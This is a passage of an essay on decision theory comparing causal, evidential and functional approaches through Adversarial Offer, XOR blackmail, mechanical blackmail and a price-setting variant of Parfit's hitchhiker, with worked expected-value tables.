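The three probabilities sum to 1, so these two chances sum to 1 + p₀ and cannot both be below one half. One of the boxes therefore has at least a one-half chance of holding $3, which gives it an expected value of at least $1.50, or $0.50 more than its price. His choice cannot alter yesterday's prediction, so he treats these chances as fixed and buys.

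But she probably predicted which box he would pick. That box holds $3 only if she was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25, so his average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Once he has paid, he knows which box he chose and agrees with her that he should expect a loss. A CDT agent can foresee this regret and still buys.

An EDT buyer conditions on each option, expects −$0.25 from buying either box and $0 from buying neither, and so declines. An FDT buyer also declines, because he reasons that the seller's model of his procedure would return whatever the procedure returns. If she instead predicted from something merely correlated with his choice, he would treat her prediction as fixed and could lose money as a CDT buyer does.

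A seller who correctly predicts a refusal fills both boxes, so three times in four an agent who refuses passes up a $2 profit. Refusing differs from one-boxing, though a causal theorist might call it the same mistake. Two-boxing pays more whatever the opaque box holds, whereas buying a box pays less than refusing whenever that box is empty. The CDT buyer's box is empty three times in four. In those cases he can't say that he made the best of the situation he was given, because with the same contents he would have done better to keep his dollar.

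The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than a random guess, which would be right half the time. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects him to leave. At 51% accuracy, $2.02 is enough. He still values one of the boxes at a cent or more above its price, and she makes about a cent per sale. People do seem to be this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

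They also turn the scheme into a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss, where before the buyer lost only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT buyer cannot bind himself to refuse the boxes, so he forecasts his own purchase as an outside observer would, expects to lose $0.25, and pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. An agent that followed EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the mistake is Tuesday's choice.

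In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent also abandons a commitment it would earlier have paid for, but it changes its mind because the prediction has been made in the meantime. No comparable event occurs between Monday and Tuesday.

### Randomising, deliberating and declining

A buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict makes $0.50 on average, so a causal theorist may say that rational buyers randomise. But CDT doesn't tell them to, because a CDT agent expects tossing a coin to be no better than taking the box he rates more highly. If he rates the boxes equally, an extra cent in one may be enough to break the tie. The seller can also deter him from randomising by watching him and emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so he picks a box without the coin and she profits as before. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose source code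 she has read, she can predict whatever it does.

A related defence is that nobody could set up such a problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues this about Newcomb insurance, in which a participant takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw it. Under one way of applying CDT, each tentative choice makes the other look better. Neal imagines a participant who sees his current choice on a display and keeps pressing a button to change it during a ten-hour countdown. His final choice may be close to random, in which case he has no reason to believe that the predictor's advertised accuracy holds for him. Neal allows for a predictor who simulates people's thoughts, but thinks that CDT then gives sensible advice, because a participant who might be the simulation can cause the prediction.

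Adversarial Offer is unstable in the same way, but Neal's objection does not protect the buyer, because the buyer's calculation does not use the seller's accuracy. He buys even if he thinks he is unpredictable, as long as he believes she filled the boxes by her rule. With the right sum in the boxes, she profits if he is one percentage point more predictable than he thinks. The objection is stronger against the Monday offer, because he pays to cancel only if he expects her to have predicted him.

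Many causal theorists think the buyer should deliberate until his beliefs settle. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes how. The buyer works out which act looks best, becomes more confident that he will do it, revises his view of what the seller predicted, and recalculates until nothing changes. In Adversarial Offer, he ends up evenly divided between the two boxes. Each looks worth at least $0.50 more than its price, so he rules out refusing. He must still take one of them, and if the seller can tell which, he loses $0.25 on average.

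Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. He prefers a form of CDT on which an act must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice. Neither buying a particular box nor refusing meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will resolve, the buyer profits on average and outperforms EDT agents. If the seller can foresee it, there is no stable state, and Schwarz finds refusing intuitively better, though he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no answer here. This is a large concession, because the theory then gives no firm advice against counterparties who read the agent well enough to exploit it.

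Stable beliefs also keep the agent from seeing the value of being unpredictable. In a version of the problem called Death in Damascus, Death has foreseen where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and values survival at $1,000,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent who follows the philosopher James Joyce's version of the procedure settles on a 50.05% probability of staying. He then chooses as though he had about an even chance of living, although he knows that Death will find him. He won't pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give him a real 50% chance, since it seems to add nothing. Solomon finds indifference to such a coin plausible because it helps an agent who was heading for the wrong city and harms one who was heading for the right city, but this agent knows that without the coin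 he is always heading for the wrong city.

Risk aversion doesn't reliably stop a CDT agent from buying in Adversarial Offer. Solomon proposes that a cautious agent decline to bet in a similar case, the Frustrater, where the agent can take a safe $40 instead of one of two boxes that together hold $100. Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, which counts the worst outcome in full and discounts the chance of doing better, for example by squaring it. With even odds on the two boxes in Adversarial Offer, a purchase is then worth −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25, so the buyer declines. But once the buyer is sure he will decline, he thinks it 75% likely that the seller filled both boxes. Buying is then worth at least −$1 + 0.75² × $3, or about $0.69, so he wants to buy. If the seller's errors fall evenly on the other two options, the buyer's beliefs about his own choice are stable only when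 he thinks he is about 95% likely to buy.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a better way to decline. The buyer could use several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then refuses both boxes, as long as he still uses both distributions once he knows that he will refuse. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is better on every distribution. The drawback is that he turns down two bets even though one must be good if the other is bad, and some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of such a pair.

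They also consider a CDT agent that follows the policy it would have chosen just before its first decision in the problem. This agent refuses the Monday offer, because buying nothing is better than paying to cancel. When there is no Monday offer, it still buys a box, because the seller has already read it before its first decision. A trivial earlier decision can also change which policy the agent follows. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. It takes one box, but it would take two if it hadn't faced the peppermint decision. An updateless CDT agent that judges its policy from before the reading avoids both problems.

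### The termite letter

EDT agents avoid losing money to the seller because they treat their own acts as evidence about her prediction, but the same reasoning makes them lose money in XOR blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) introduced this case as "Evidential Blackmail", with an AI system that trades shares as the victim. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the victim owns a house instead.

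A homeowner has heard a rumour that he has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor, greedy but known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how he would respond to a letter from her. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- he has no termites, and he will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- he has termites, and he will not pay her on receiving the letter.

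The letter explains this arrangement. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because the sender did not put the termites there and threatens no harm.

Assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs. An EDT homeowner who has received the letter conditions on each response. If he pays, he has no termites and loses $1,000. If he refuses, he has termites and loses $1,000,000. He therefore pays, however unlikely the rumour seemed beforehand. To find the cost, let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives, and compare paying and refusing as policies.

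| Policy | No termites (1 − p) | Termites (p) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | letter comes, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | no letter, loses nothing | letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 |

Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers but lose an extra (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. If p is 1%, they lose $10,990 instead of $10,000. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, a trading system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. An EDT system pays $99.6 million on average, although the scandal would cost only $600,000 in expectation and paying does nothing to prevent it.

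Refusing to pay is better by two measures. Paying costs $1,000 whether or not the house has termites, and a policy of paying costs an average of (1 − p) × $1,000 across all homeowners, where p is the probability of termites. Among people who receive the letter, payers look better off because none of them has termites and all the refusers do, but the predictor selects the recipients to produce this pattern. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes measuring the results of making a whole population follow a theory. If everyone adopted EDT before the predictor read them, the predictor would collect $1,000 from every house without termites.

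She doesn't have to be infallible either. If p is 1% and she predicts responses with 90% accuracy, a homeowner who gets the letter puts the chance of termites at about 0.1% if he pays and 8.3% if he refuses. For an EDT agent, that difference is worth far more than $1,000.

CDT and FDT homeowners both refuse, but for different reasons. The CDT agent's response can't affect whether the house has termites, so he gives the infestation the same probability whether he pays or not, and paying only loses him $1,000. The FDT agent imagines his procedure returning "pay", which would change whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares ask each agent, after he has refused, what would have happened if he had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there and he would be $1,000 poorer, which means that an infallible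 predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that he would never have received the letter. The CDT agent's way of imagining alternatives does him no harm here, but it also leads him to buy a box from the seller.

An updateless EDT agent also refuses to pay, and avoids this exploitation, because it chooses its policy before any letter arrives. At that point, having a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, so the agent compares the two average losses in the table and picks the policy with the smaller one.

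### How defenders of EDT answer

Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" is a well-known evidentialist answer to the smoking lesion problem. A smoker who notices his craving already has whatever evidence smoking would give him, so smoking adds nothing to what he knows about the lesion. The defence doesn't work on the letter, because the letter's condition refers to what the homeowner actually does. He pays even if he understands his own inclinations perfectly. Requiring him to still endorse his choice once he is confident he will make it doesn't help either, because refusing still looks like proof of termites. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Levinstein and Soares's argument, likewise says that the changes to EDT that make it smoke do not make it refuse here. The only way Yudkowsky and Soares see to stop an EDT agent from paying is to make it so certain of refusing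 that it cannot condition on paying.

Another defence supposes that the predictor simulates the homeowner reading the letter, so he can't tell whether he is the man or the simulation. If he reasons that a simulation reads the letter whether or not there are termites, then reading it is no evidence about them. The chance of termites is p whatever he does, and he refuses. But if he gives equal weight to every reader of the letter, real or simulated, the letter is still evidence. With p at 1%, the chance of termites is about 0.5% if he pays and 2% if he refuses, so he still pays. The defence therefore requires both a predictor who uses simulations and a disputed view about how to reason when one doesn't know which observer one is.

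A better defence is that an EDT agent would commit to refusing before the letter came, and would pay up to (1 − p) × $1,000 to do so. On this view, XOR blackmail is an objection to updating before choosing, not to evidential reasoning itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer class the case with the transparent Newcomb problem, as one where EDT agents disagree with their earlier selves. An evidential theorist can explain the disagreement, since a commitment to refuse stops being evidence about whether the letter will come once it has arrived. The explanation is reasonable, but a homeowner who follows EDT after receiving the letter still loses $1,000.

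In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, as if an agent could improve its situation by arranging to hear better things about it. Isaacs and Levinstein agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), but don't think Newcomb's problem shows this. They blame EDT for treating an act as evidence about facts the agent cannot influence. FDT does not do this, since it counts the prediction as something the agent can influence, so FDT agents can take one box without managing the news.

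They think XOR blackmail supports the charge, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a light, which is green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he always responds to red the same way.

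John now sees red. If he doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he pays, this may be the second round and his earlier payment may have rigged the light, so red is weaker evidence and the chance falls to about 86.7%. The exact figures come from a version in which the two lights differ in brightness, to avoid a dispute about reasoning from identical experiences. An EDT agent pays, though the coin has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who pays a forecasting company to send false alarms so that each warning will worry him less.

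One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Here the same question counts against EDT, because those who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, and have less money. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, would apply the ostrich comparison only to theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but say that the label matters less than the dollar John wasted.

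John's payment depends on his predicting himself, and a bookmaker can profit from that kind of self-prediction without reading anyone's mind. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a woman who may wake in both a white room and a black room, with no memory of the other waking. In the white room, she thinks it two-thirds likely that she also wakes in the black room, and someone offers her a bet. She takes accepting it as strong evidence that she accepts in the black room too, and accepting in both rooms gains her a total of 18. If she wakes only in the white room, accepting loses her 24. An evidential agent expects to gain ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts. Together with an earlier bet, this guarantees her a loss. A causal agent in the white room ignores what she might do in the black room and turns the bet down.

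## Blackmail by someone who first checks whether the victim would pay

Only EDT agents pay the sender of the termite letter. The others refuse because paying does nothing about the termites. Ordinary blackmail is harder to resist, since paying does prevent the harm. Soares and Fallenstein described such a case, in which a researcher threatens an AI system that trades shares. Yudkowsky and Soares adapted it into a problem they call mechanical blackmail.

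A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. Publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, notifies the victim by letter and publishes the information unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop it. She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to ruin herself, so she first predicts whether he would pay if he got the letter, and starts the program only if she predicts that he would.

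The blackmailer has good reason to check. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so starting the program is worth the risk only if she is more than about 99.9% (1,000,000/1,001,000) sure of payment. We assume for now that she always predicts the victim's response correctly.

### Who pays

A CDT agent who receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and he would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. An EDT agent already knows that the letter has come, so he compares the same two losses and also pays. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, which is why she threatens them. Before she made her prediction, either agent would have paid to bind himself to refuse.

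An FDT agent considers what would follow if his procedure returned "pay" on receiving the letter. The blackmailer would have predicted this and started the program, costing him $1,000. If it returned "refuse", she would have predicted that and left him alone, and he would lose nothing. He therefore refuses, and the letter never comes. Even with the letter in his hand, he wouldn't want to switch to CDT just this once, because he expects that making such exceptions would attract more blackmail.

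Schwarz finds it odd that this reasoning judges refusal entirely by a situation in which nobody has threatened the victim, so he has nothing to refuse. The forum post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* looks for ways to make sense of the recommendation to refuse. One is to suppose that other branches of reality exist and that the victim's refusal protects him there. Another is to say that his refusal makes the reality in which the blackmailer threatened him impossible. Neither is needed to calculate which policy loses less money, but anyone who thinks an act must be justified by what it does for the person performing it will want some such account.

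The outcome also depends on when the blackmailer reads the victim's source code. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail variant, a researcher obtains a trading system's original source code, and the system then has a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release a virus. The virus would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each, and she demands $100 million to deactivate it. She knows the system has this chance and works out from the original code whether it will rewrite itself.

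A CDT system declines to bind itself, as it would if it were a hitchhiker whose face the driver had already studied, because a rewrite could only make it refuse a threat that was coming anyway. If it is certain that the blackmailer expects it to stay as it is, it would pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. Letting the system choose a whole policy doesn't help if it counts only the effects that policy has had since the system was created. Such a system still pays in this case, although it refuses in the original one.

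### How often she can be wrong

Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes errs. Let e be the probability that a victim who would refuse receives the threat anyway, and assume that one who would pay always receives it. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is the better policy when

e × $1,000,000 < $1,000, that is, when e < 0.1%.

| Chance that a refuser gets the threat | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | FDT agent |
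|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | pays |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that with a 0.09% chance of error, the FDT agent refuses to pay, even when he holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misread him. They then say that the agent pays if the chance of error is "0.011%", which appears to be a misprint for 0.11%. At 0.011% he would lose only $110 on average by refusing, so the case for refusing would be stronger than in their first example.

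Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer reads victims far more accurately than the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has to read passengers. Suppose the blackmailer recognises payers and refusers equally well, with accuracy p. A refuser then receives the threat with probability 1 − p and a payer with probability p, so refusing is better only if p exceeds 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. The driver needs to be right only 50.03% of the time. The thresholds differ because a passenger who pays gives up $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000, while a victim who refuses risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. An FDT agent facing readers who are right 95% of the time would therefore pay both the driver and the blackmailer.

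A blackmailer with that accuracy may not find it worthwhile to threaten anyone. Suppose half of her potential victims would refuse. For every payer she collects $1,000 from, she loses e × $1,000,000 on average to a refuser, so she profits only if e is below 0.1%, which is also the range in which refusing is the better policy. But if only one person in ten would refuse, she profits as long as e is below 0.9%, and at that limit a refuser loses $9,000 on average. Refusers are therefore safer when more of the other potential victims would also refuse.

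### Threats sent without reading

A refuser can also receive a threat because the blackmailer never tried to read him. James, a commenter on Schwarz's post, defines a fallible blackmailer in this way, as one who sometimes makes the threat whatever the victim would do. These threats count towards e just as misreadings do. If a share u of blackmailers threaten everyone, and the rest misread a refuser with probability m, then

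e = u + (1 − u) × m.

Refusing loses its advantage over paying if just one blackmailer in a thousand doesn't check whether the victim would pay, even when the others never misjudge this. If two in a thousand don't check, refusers lose $2,000 on average and payers lose $1,000.

In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer who threatened everyone would lose money unless fewer than about one victim in a thousand refused. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied describes a predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing fact private, and for whom making the threat is only slightly costly. If each threat costs her $1, she can profit from threatening everyone as long as more than one person in a hundred pays, so she has little need to predict who will. If she does threaten everyone, refusing does not prevent the threat, and an FDT agent pays whenever the embarrassment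 would cost him more than $100.

An FDT agent may therefore pay blackmail in some cases. How well he would do by always refusing depends on the mix of blackmailers he meets, so he has to estimate that mix before deciding. He can also adopt a policy of paying when the threat went to everybody and refusing when the sender had studied him, but this works only if he can tell the two apart. A blackmailer who reads people has a motive to look like one who doesn't, or to deliberately commit herself to the threat first.

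Careless blackmailers also help careful ones get paid. When e is 0.09%, an FDT agent refuses a demand for $1,000 but would pay $800, because refusing costs him $900 on average. A blackmailer who knows this can lower her demand and collect. Refusing high demands limits what she can take from him to about e × $1,000,000, which is zero only if refusers never receive threats.

### A demand for one dollar

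Schwarz thinks this calculation is irrelevant once the threat has arrived. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. He thinks you should obviously pay, and calls FDT's advice to refuse insane. You have already received the threat and can't change that, even if people who refuse rarely receive such threats. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that you are certain never to face a similar situation again. The second condition removes the ordinary causal reason for refusing, which is that paying invites further demands.

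James replied that an FDT agent does not always refuse here. The smaller the demand is compared with the damage, the more accurate the blackmailer has to be before refusing makes sense. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, an FDT agent pays unless the blackmailer's error rate e is below one in a million. Schwarz accepted this but correctly answered that one can still describe a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. If e is one in ten million, a policy of refusing costs 10 cents on average and a policy of paying costs $1, so an FDT agent who gets the letter refuses and loses $1,000,000 when paying $1 would have prevented it.

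The blogger omnizoid proposed a more extreme version of the example, in which a blackmailer picks one victim a year and has only a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of picking somebody who wouldn't give in. Heighn quotes this version in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* and answers that an almost certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one in a googol chance of losing $1,000,000.

This answer needs one more step, because omnizoid's figure describes the blackmailer's victims as a group. If almost nobody would refuse to pay, nearly all her victims would be payers even if she chose them at random, and refusing would gain nothing. But if at least one of eight billion people would refuse, she must still be reading people extremely accurately to avoid him so consistently, so Heighn's conclusion stands.

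In a reply, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid grants that people who refuse to pay do better on average but denies that this makes refusing rational. The same disagreement arises over Bomb, where the sum to be saved is larger.

However, the example matters less in practice than it seems to. To threaten fewer than one refuser in a million, a blackmailer would have to predict people's choices better than anyone has reason to expect. Against the blackmailers a person might actually meet, FDT recommends that the victim pay the dollar, as Schwarz does.

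As in Bomb, the victim might wonder whether he exists only in the blackmailer's prediction. When a reader raised this possibility, Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version. Even if a CDT agent is unsure and cares about his real self, this doubt gives him little reason to refuse mechanical blackmail. Refusing saves his real self $1,000 if he is the simulation and costs an extra $999,000 if he isn't, so he would have to be 99.9% sure he was the simulation to justify refusing.

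### Pride as a substitute for FDT

Schwarz also objects that an agent can deter blackmail without giving up CDT. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion, and exposure would hurt them both. If Donald is so proud that he would rather have them both hurt than submit, refusing is the best act by CDT's standard. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have dealt with blackmail this way, by changing what people want rather than how they choose.

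Heighn objects in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* that giving Donald a sense of pride replaces the problem with an easier one. He also objects that Schwarz needs a different change to the agent's values for each case, since Donald needs pride but a prisoner facing her clone needs to care about the clone.

The first complaint seems unfair to Schwarz, who asks what sort of agent would do well in a world like ours. A designer can give an agent pride and still measure its success in dollars. Economists do much the same in the indirect evolutionary approach, where preferences determine how people behave but material payoffs determine which preferences survive. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), a preference that departs from material self-interest directly lowers its owner's payoff but can indirectly raise it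 through how others respond. One example is Robert Frank's 1987 model, described in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), in which a conscience commits its owner to keeping his word and other people infer from imperfect signals who has one.

Heighn's second complaint has more force, because the adjustment has to be the right size. For a CDT agent to refuse in mechanical blackmail, paying must feel at least $999,000 worse to him than losing the money. If the blow to his pride is equivalent to losing only $500,000, he still pays, feels terrible about it, and deters nobody. The economists Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh discuss a similar difficulty in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (2003). They ask how a taste for revenge could evolve from low levels at which it only does harm, and why imitators who look vengeful but avoid the losses that come with taking revenge don't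 take over.

Friedman and Singh's later model, in *Equilibrium vengeance* (2009), shows where that loss comes from. One player can walk away, leaving both players with 0, or trust a partner. If the partner cooperates, each gets 1. If he defects, he gets 2 and she loses 1, but she can then take revenge, giving up c for each unit of harm she inflicts. If her taste for revenge has strength v, she gives up v and inflicts v/c, which reduces his payoff from defecting to 2 − v/c. When v is greater than c, this is less than the 1 he gets by cooperating, so he cooperates and her taste for revenge does her no harm. But if he defects by accident, or because he thought she was less vengeful, she loses 1 + v instead of 1.

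Friedman and Singh find two long-run equilibria. In one, only unvengeful people survive, and they miss the gains from trust. In the other, vengeful and unvengeful people coexist and share those gains. Vengeance can therefore persist, but need not, when partners detect it imperfectly. Results in this literature depend heavily on how well others can detect preferences. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) also lets the ability to deceive others about one's preferences evolve along with those preferences.

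Pride has the same weakness against blackmailers who don't read their victims. A man proud enough to refuse in mechanical blackmail refuses whatever the chance that refusers receive threats. When that chance is 1%, he loses $10,000 on average, while an FDT agent pays and loses $1,000. If the threat was certain to come either way, he loses an extra $999,000 by refusing and deters nobody. He may not regret refusing, since he would rather lose the money than submit, but a designer who cares about the money would regret giving an agent that pride.

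A designer could make the agent's pride more selective, so that it resented demands only from people who had first checked whether it would pay and who rarely made mistakes. That agent would handle blackmail just as an FDT agent does. But the designer would have to estimate the error rate e, compare it with the ratio of the demand to the damage, and revise the agent's feelings whenever the mix of blackmailers changed. An FDT agent does this calculation for itself. Ordinary pride is much simpler and works well enough where nearly every blackmailer checks carefully before making a threat.

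## A rescuer who sets the price after reading the passenger

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver charges a fixed fare and reads her passenger only to learn whether he will pay it. A driver who reads people that well could also work out the most he would pay and charge him that, even if she would otherwise have driven him home for nothing.

The driver in this case is decent but not generous. Taking the passenger to town costs her $5, and she values saving a life at $6, so she gains $1 even if she rescues him for free. She would like more, so she offers him a ride only if he promises to pay a price she names. She would leave him there if he couldn't honestly promise. But she can foresee exactly what he will do in town, so she never names a price he would refuse to pay. The passenger values his life at $1,000,000 and gets $200 worth of satisfaction from keeping a promise. He doesn't know how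 she chose the price. He assumes, as in Parfit's story, that her terms are fixed and that she abandons anyone who would not meet them.

Once in town, a CDT passenger weighs the price against the satisfaction of keeping his word. He pays anything below $200, so the rescuer asks for $199.99. An EDT passenger pays the same, because he already knows he got the ride. An FDT passenger considers what would follow if his procedure returned "refuse", and concludes that the rescuer would have left him to die. Paying is worth $1,000,200 to him, less the price, so she asks for $1,000,199.99.

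| | CDT passenger | FDT passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $199.99 | $1,000,199.99 |
| Passenger's gain over being left behind | $1,000,000.01 | $0.01 |
| Driver's gain | $200.99 | $1,000,200.99 |

The CDT passenger ends up exactly $1,000,000 better off. Anyone picking a decision theory for this passenger who could not tell him about the driver would pick CDT.

The result depends on the driver's decency. A CDT passenger who cared nothing for promises would pay nothing, but the driver would still take him because she gains $1 from the rescue itself. If the rescue instead left her $200 worse off, she would leave him behind because he would not cover her loss, while the FDT passenger would still get home.

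The CDT passenger gets a low price only because nobody can trust him to pay more than $200, not because causal reasoning makes him a tough bargainer. Suppose that, after hearing the rescuer's price, he could sign an irrevocable order for his bank to pay it. Signing would cause her to rescue him, so he would sign for almost any sum up to the value of his life, and she would charge him about $1,000,000.

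### What the passenger knows about the driver

An FDT passenger who understands how this driver sets her prices will not pay $1,000,199.99. If his procedure returned "refuse" at every price, she would have foreseen that and driven him home for free, since a free rescue is still worth $1 to her. He therefore refuses and gets home without paying anything.

But the passenger has to know this about the driver. If she is actually selfish and he refuses, he dies. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT agents with accurate beliefs do at least as well as their rivals, and this passenger is mistaken about the driver. That answers the objection in theory but helps little in practice, because sellers often know more about their customers than the customers know about how prices are set.

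Still, only an extraordinarily trusting passenger would lose the whole sum. At $1,000,199.99, refusing costs him one cent if the driver's terms are fixed, and could save him about $1,000,000 if she tailored the price to him, so a suspicion of about one in a hundred million is enough to make him refuse. At lower prices, he loses more by refusing if her terms are fixed, so he has to consider what sort of drivers he is likely to meet.

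### Paying any price, no price or up to a cap

Ignoring the $200, suppose a share d of drivers are decent. They read the passenger perfectly, charge the most he would pay, and take him for free if he would pay nothing. The rest are selfish. They charge a fixed $1,000 and take only passengers who will pay it. The passenger can't tell the two kinds apart, so he needs one policy for both.

If he would pay any price below $1,000,000, the decent drivers take practically everything and the selfish ones leave him with $999,000. If he would never pay, the decent drivers take him for free and the selfish ones let him die. If he would pay up to a cap of $1,000, everyone takes him and everyone charges $1,000. His average gains, to the nearest dollar, are:

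| Share of decent drivers | Pay any price | Never pay | Pay up to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $899,100 | $100,000 | $999,000 |
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 | $999,000 |
| 90% | $99,900 | $900,000 | $999,000 |
| 99.95% | $500 | $999,500 | $999,000 |

The cap beats paying any price as long as there are any decent drivers at all, and beats never paying as long as fewer than 99.9% of drivers are decent. More generally, write V for the value of his life, f for the selfish drivers' fare and k for a cap at least as high as f. The cap beats never paying when

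(1 − d)(V − f) > d × k.

The left side is what he gains from selfish drivers who would otherwise have left him, and the right side is what he pays decent drivers who would have charged nothing.

Choosing the cap is harder if selfish drivers charge different fares. Suppose half of all drivers are decent and a few of the selfish ones charge $10,000 instead of $1,000. Raising the cap to $10,000 costs the passenger an extra $9,000 whenever he meets a decent driver, but saves his life when he meets one of the expensive drivers. The higher cap is worth it if expensive drivers make up more than about 0.9% of the selfish ones. Because death is so much worse than overpaying, he should set the cap high enough to cover fares he thinks unlikely.

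The CDT passenger who values honesty at $200 already has a cap on what he will pay, just below $200, but he didn't choose it to suit the drivers. It works well with decent drivers, but a driver who charges $1,000 will leave him to die. An FDT passenger who has some idea of the mix of drivers can choose a cap to suit it. The example of the decent driver is therefore a good argument against paying whatever anyone asks. It is a poor argument against choosing policies in advance, since a cap is also a policy.

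### Broad and narrow compliance

Philosophers were discussing this kind of exploitation long before FDT. *Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) argued that people whose dispositions others can partly detect do better if they are disposed to keep fair agreements, because others will cooperate with them. But a person who keeps every agreement that leaves him better off than no agreement invites bad terms. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) explains the argument that such "broadly compliant" people make it worthwhile for others to insist on most of the gains, and so end up with very little. The FDT passenger who pays $1,000,199.99 is broadly compliant. Gauthier instead recommended "narrow compliance", which means cooperating only when one gets at least a fair share.

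Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that narrow compliance is not in the individual's interest. One person who refuses unfair terms loses every deal with people who demand them, but hardly changes how many people demand them. Those who accept unfair terms can still benefit from the deterrence that the refusers provide. Koons illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two narrow compliers get 2 each and two broad compliers get 1 each, but when a broad complier meets a narrow one, the broad complier gets 3 and the narrow one gets 0.

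Koons's remedy is for narrow compliers to shun broad compliers as well as cheats, to shun anyone who deals with broad compliers, and so on without end. A broad complier among narrow ones then gets only 1, but would get 3 by joining them, so the temptation disappears. Peter Danielson had proposed that narrow compliers refuse to deal with broad compliers but tolerate people who do. Koons replies that the tolerated people would benefit from the deterrence without helping to enforce it, and that cooperation on fair terms would then break down. Even the full remedy works only if enough people adopt it together and agree on what is fair.

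The decent driver doesn't create this free-rider problem, because she prices each passenger separately. A passenger with a $1,000 cap gets the whole benefit of his cap, whatever other passengers would pay. If she studied passengers in general and posted one price for all, his refusal to pay more would mostly benefit other people, and Kraus and Coleman's objection would apply. An agent can therefore protect itself more easily when counterparties read it individually and accurately, provided it knows they are reading it.

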